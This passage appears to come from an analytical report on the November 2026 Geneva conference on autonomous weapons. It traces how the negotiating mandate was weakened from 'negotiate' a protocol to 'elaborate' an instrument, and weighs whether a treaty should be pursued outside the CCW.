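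On 22 October, 50 states, including France and Germany, called in a statement for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not back the statement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. In September the British delegate had asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the consensus, but did not say what the mandate should produce.

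The United States preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires human judgement in the use of such weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, but no new version was public by late September.

Russia wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". Its delegate said in September that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. He accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but held that each state should decide what form that control takes. He also called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

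| Proposal | Further talks | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states | 25 days of negotiations in 2027 | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Schialer (Peru) | 30 days of negotiations over 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Open-ended discussions | Voluntary guidelines |
| Russia | Discussions in the expert group | Voluntary guidelines at most |

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

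The conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted a clear majority of 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A majority also backed Schialer's plan at first.

The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). It appeared in the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, and the decisive meetings were closed, so its explanation of motives deserves some caution. The sequence of drafts is easier to establish because delegates saw them on a screen.

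- By Thursday evening the key parts of Schialer's text were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" stood as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. According to Løvold, nobody seemed sure what a framework protocol was.
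- During the night this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday the text was down to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions.
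- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). States agreed "to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They asked the expert group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

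The dispute over the verb may have mattered less than the loss of the word "protocol". "Elaborate" can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and members adopted it five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, while the parties to the CCW have agreed to write something that could equally be a voluntary code.

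The group's 2023 mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument". The new mandate is a small advance, because the group is now supposed to produce the instrument itself. For that instrument to become the treaty Guterres wanted, the group would have to agree on a text and recommend making it binding, and the parties would then have to adopt it as a protocol. Any single party could block any of these steps.

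### Two readings of the outcome

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function. Their view is reasonable, because the CCW had not produced a protocol since 2003 and Russia had resisted any mandate to negotiate. If the talks had collapsed, the September text would have had no forum to develop it.

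Critics judged the same result against what most states had asked for. Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as "watered-down", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "an empty agreement". The ICRC had warned during the conference that governments needed to act at once to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, and two more years of talks with no commitment to binding rules fall well short of that.

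The critics are closer to the truth if the outcome is measured against A/79/88. Guterres had asked for a concluded treaty by 2026, and states did not even agree to negotiate one. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) makes the failure look smaller by describing 2026 as his deadline for "launching negotiations", not for concluding them, though it also mentions his hopes for a binding deal "this year", which fits the report better. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so it will be up to his successor to press the recommendation.

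### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to act "elsewhere". A majority in the General Assembly could mandate negotiations, or a group of willing governments could hold their own conference. Earlier groups held such conferences to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban either. On both routes, no single opponent could veto the text, so it could include the ban on targeting people that was left out of the Geneva draft.

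The usual objection to a ban on autonomous weapons is that the major military powers would not join. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty, and a ban that none of the leading developers accepts would leave most of the danger in place. It could also put its members at a disadvantage, or make them fear one. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the mine treaty because they saw Russia as a threat.

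Yet the CCW does not solve this problem either, because its protocols bind only the states that choose to join them. Russia could have let the others negotiate a protocol and then declined to join it. The CCW does offer a chance that the major powers will help write the rules and later accept them. That chance was worth waiting for while they seemed willing to negotiate, but after the September deletions and the November conference it looks slim, at least for rules that go beyond existing law.

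Supporters of a treaty outside the CCW would still have to find out how many governments would join them. The 163 votes of October 2026 are a poor guide, because the draft called for negotiations in the CCW. The joint statement read out by Brazil also specified the CCW, and Britain still considers the convention "uniquely suited" to the subject. The 98 states that supported a binding instrument in November are a better guide, but they did so at a CCW conference, and that support does not commit them to negotiating a treaty without the United States, Russia or China.
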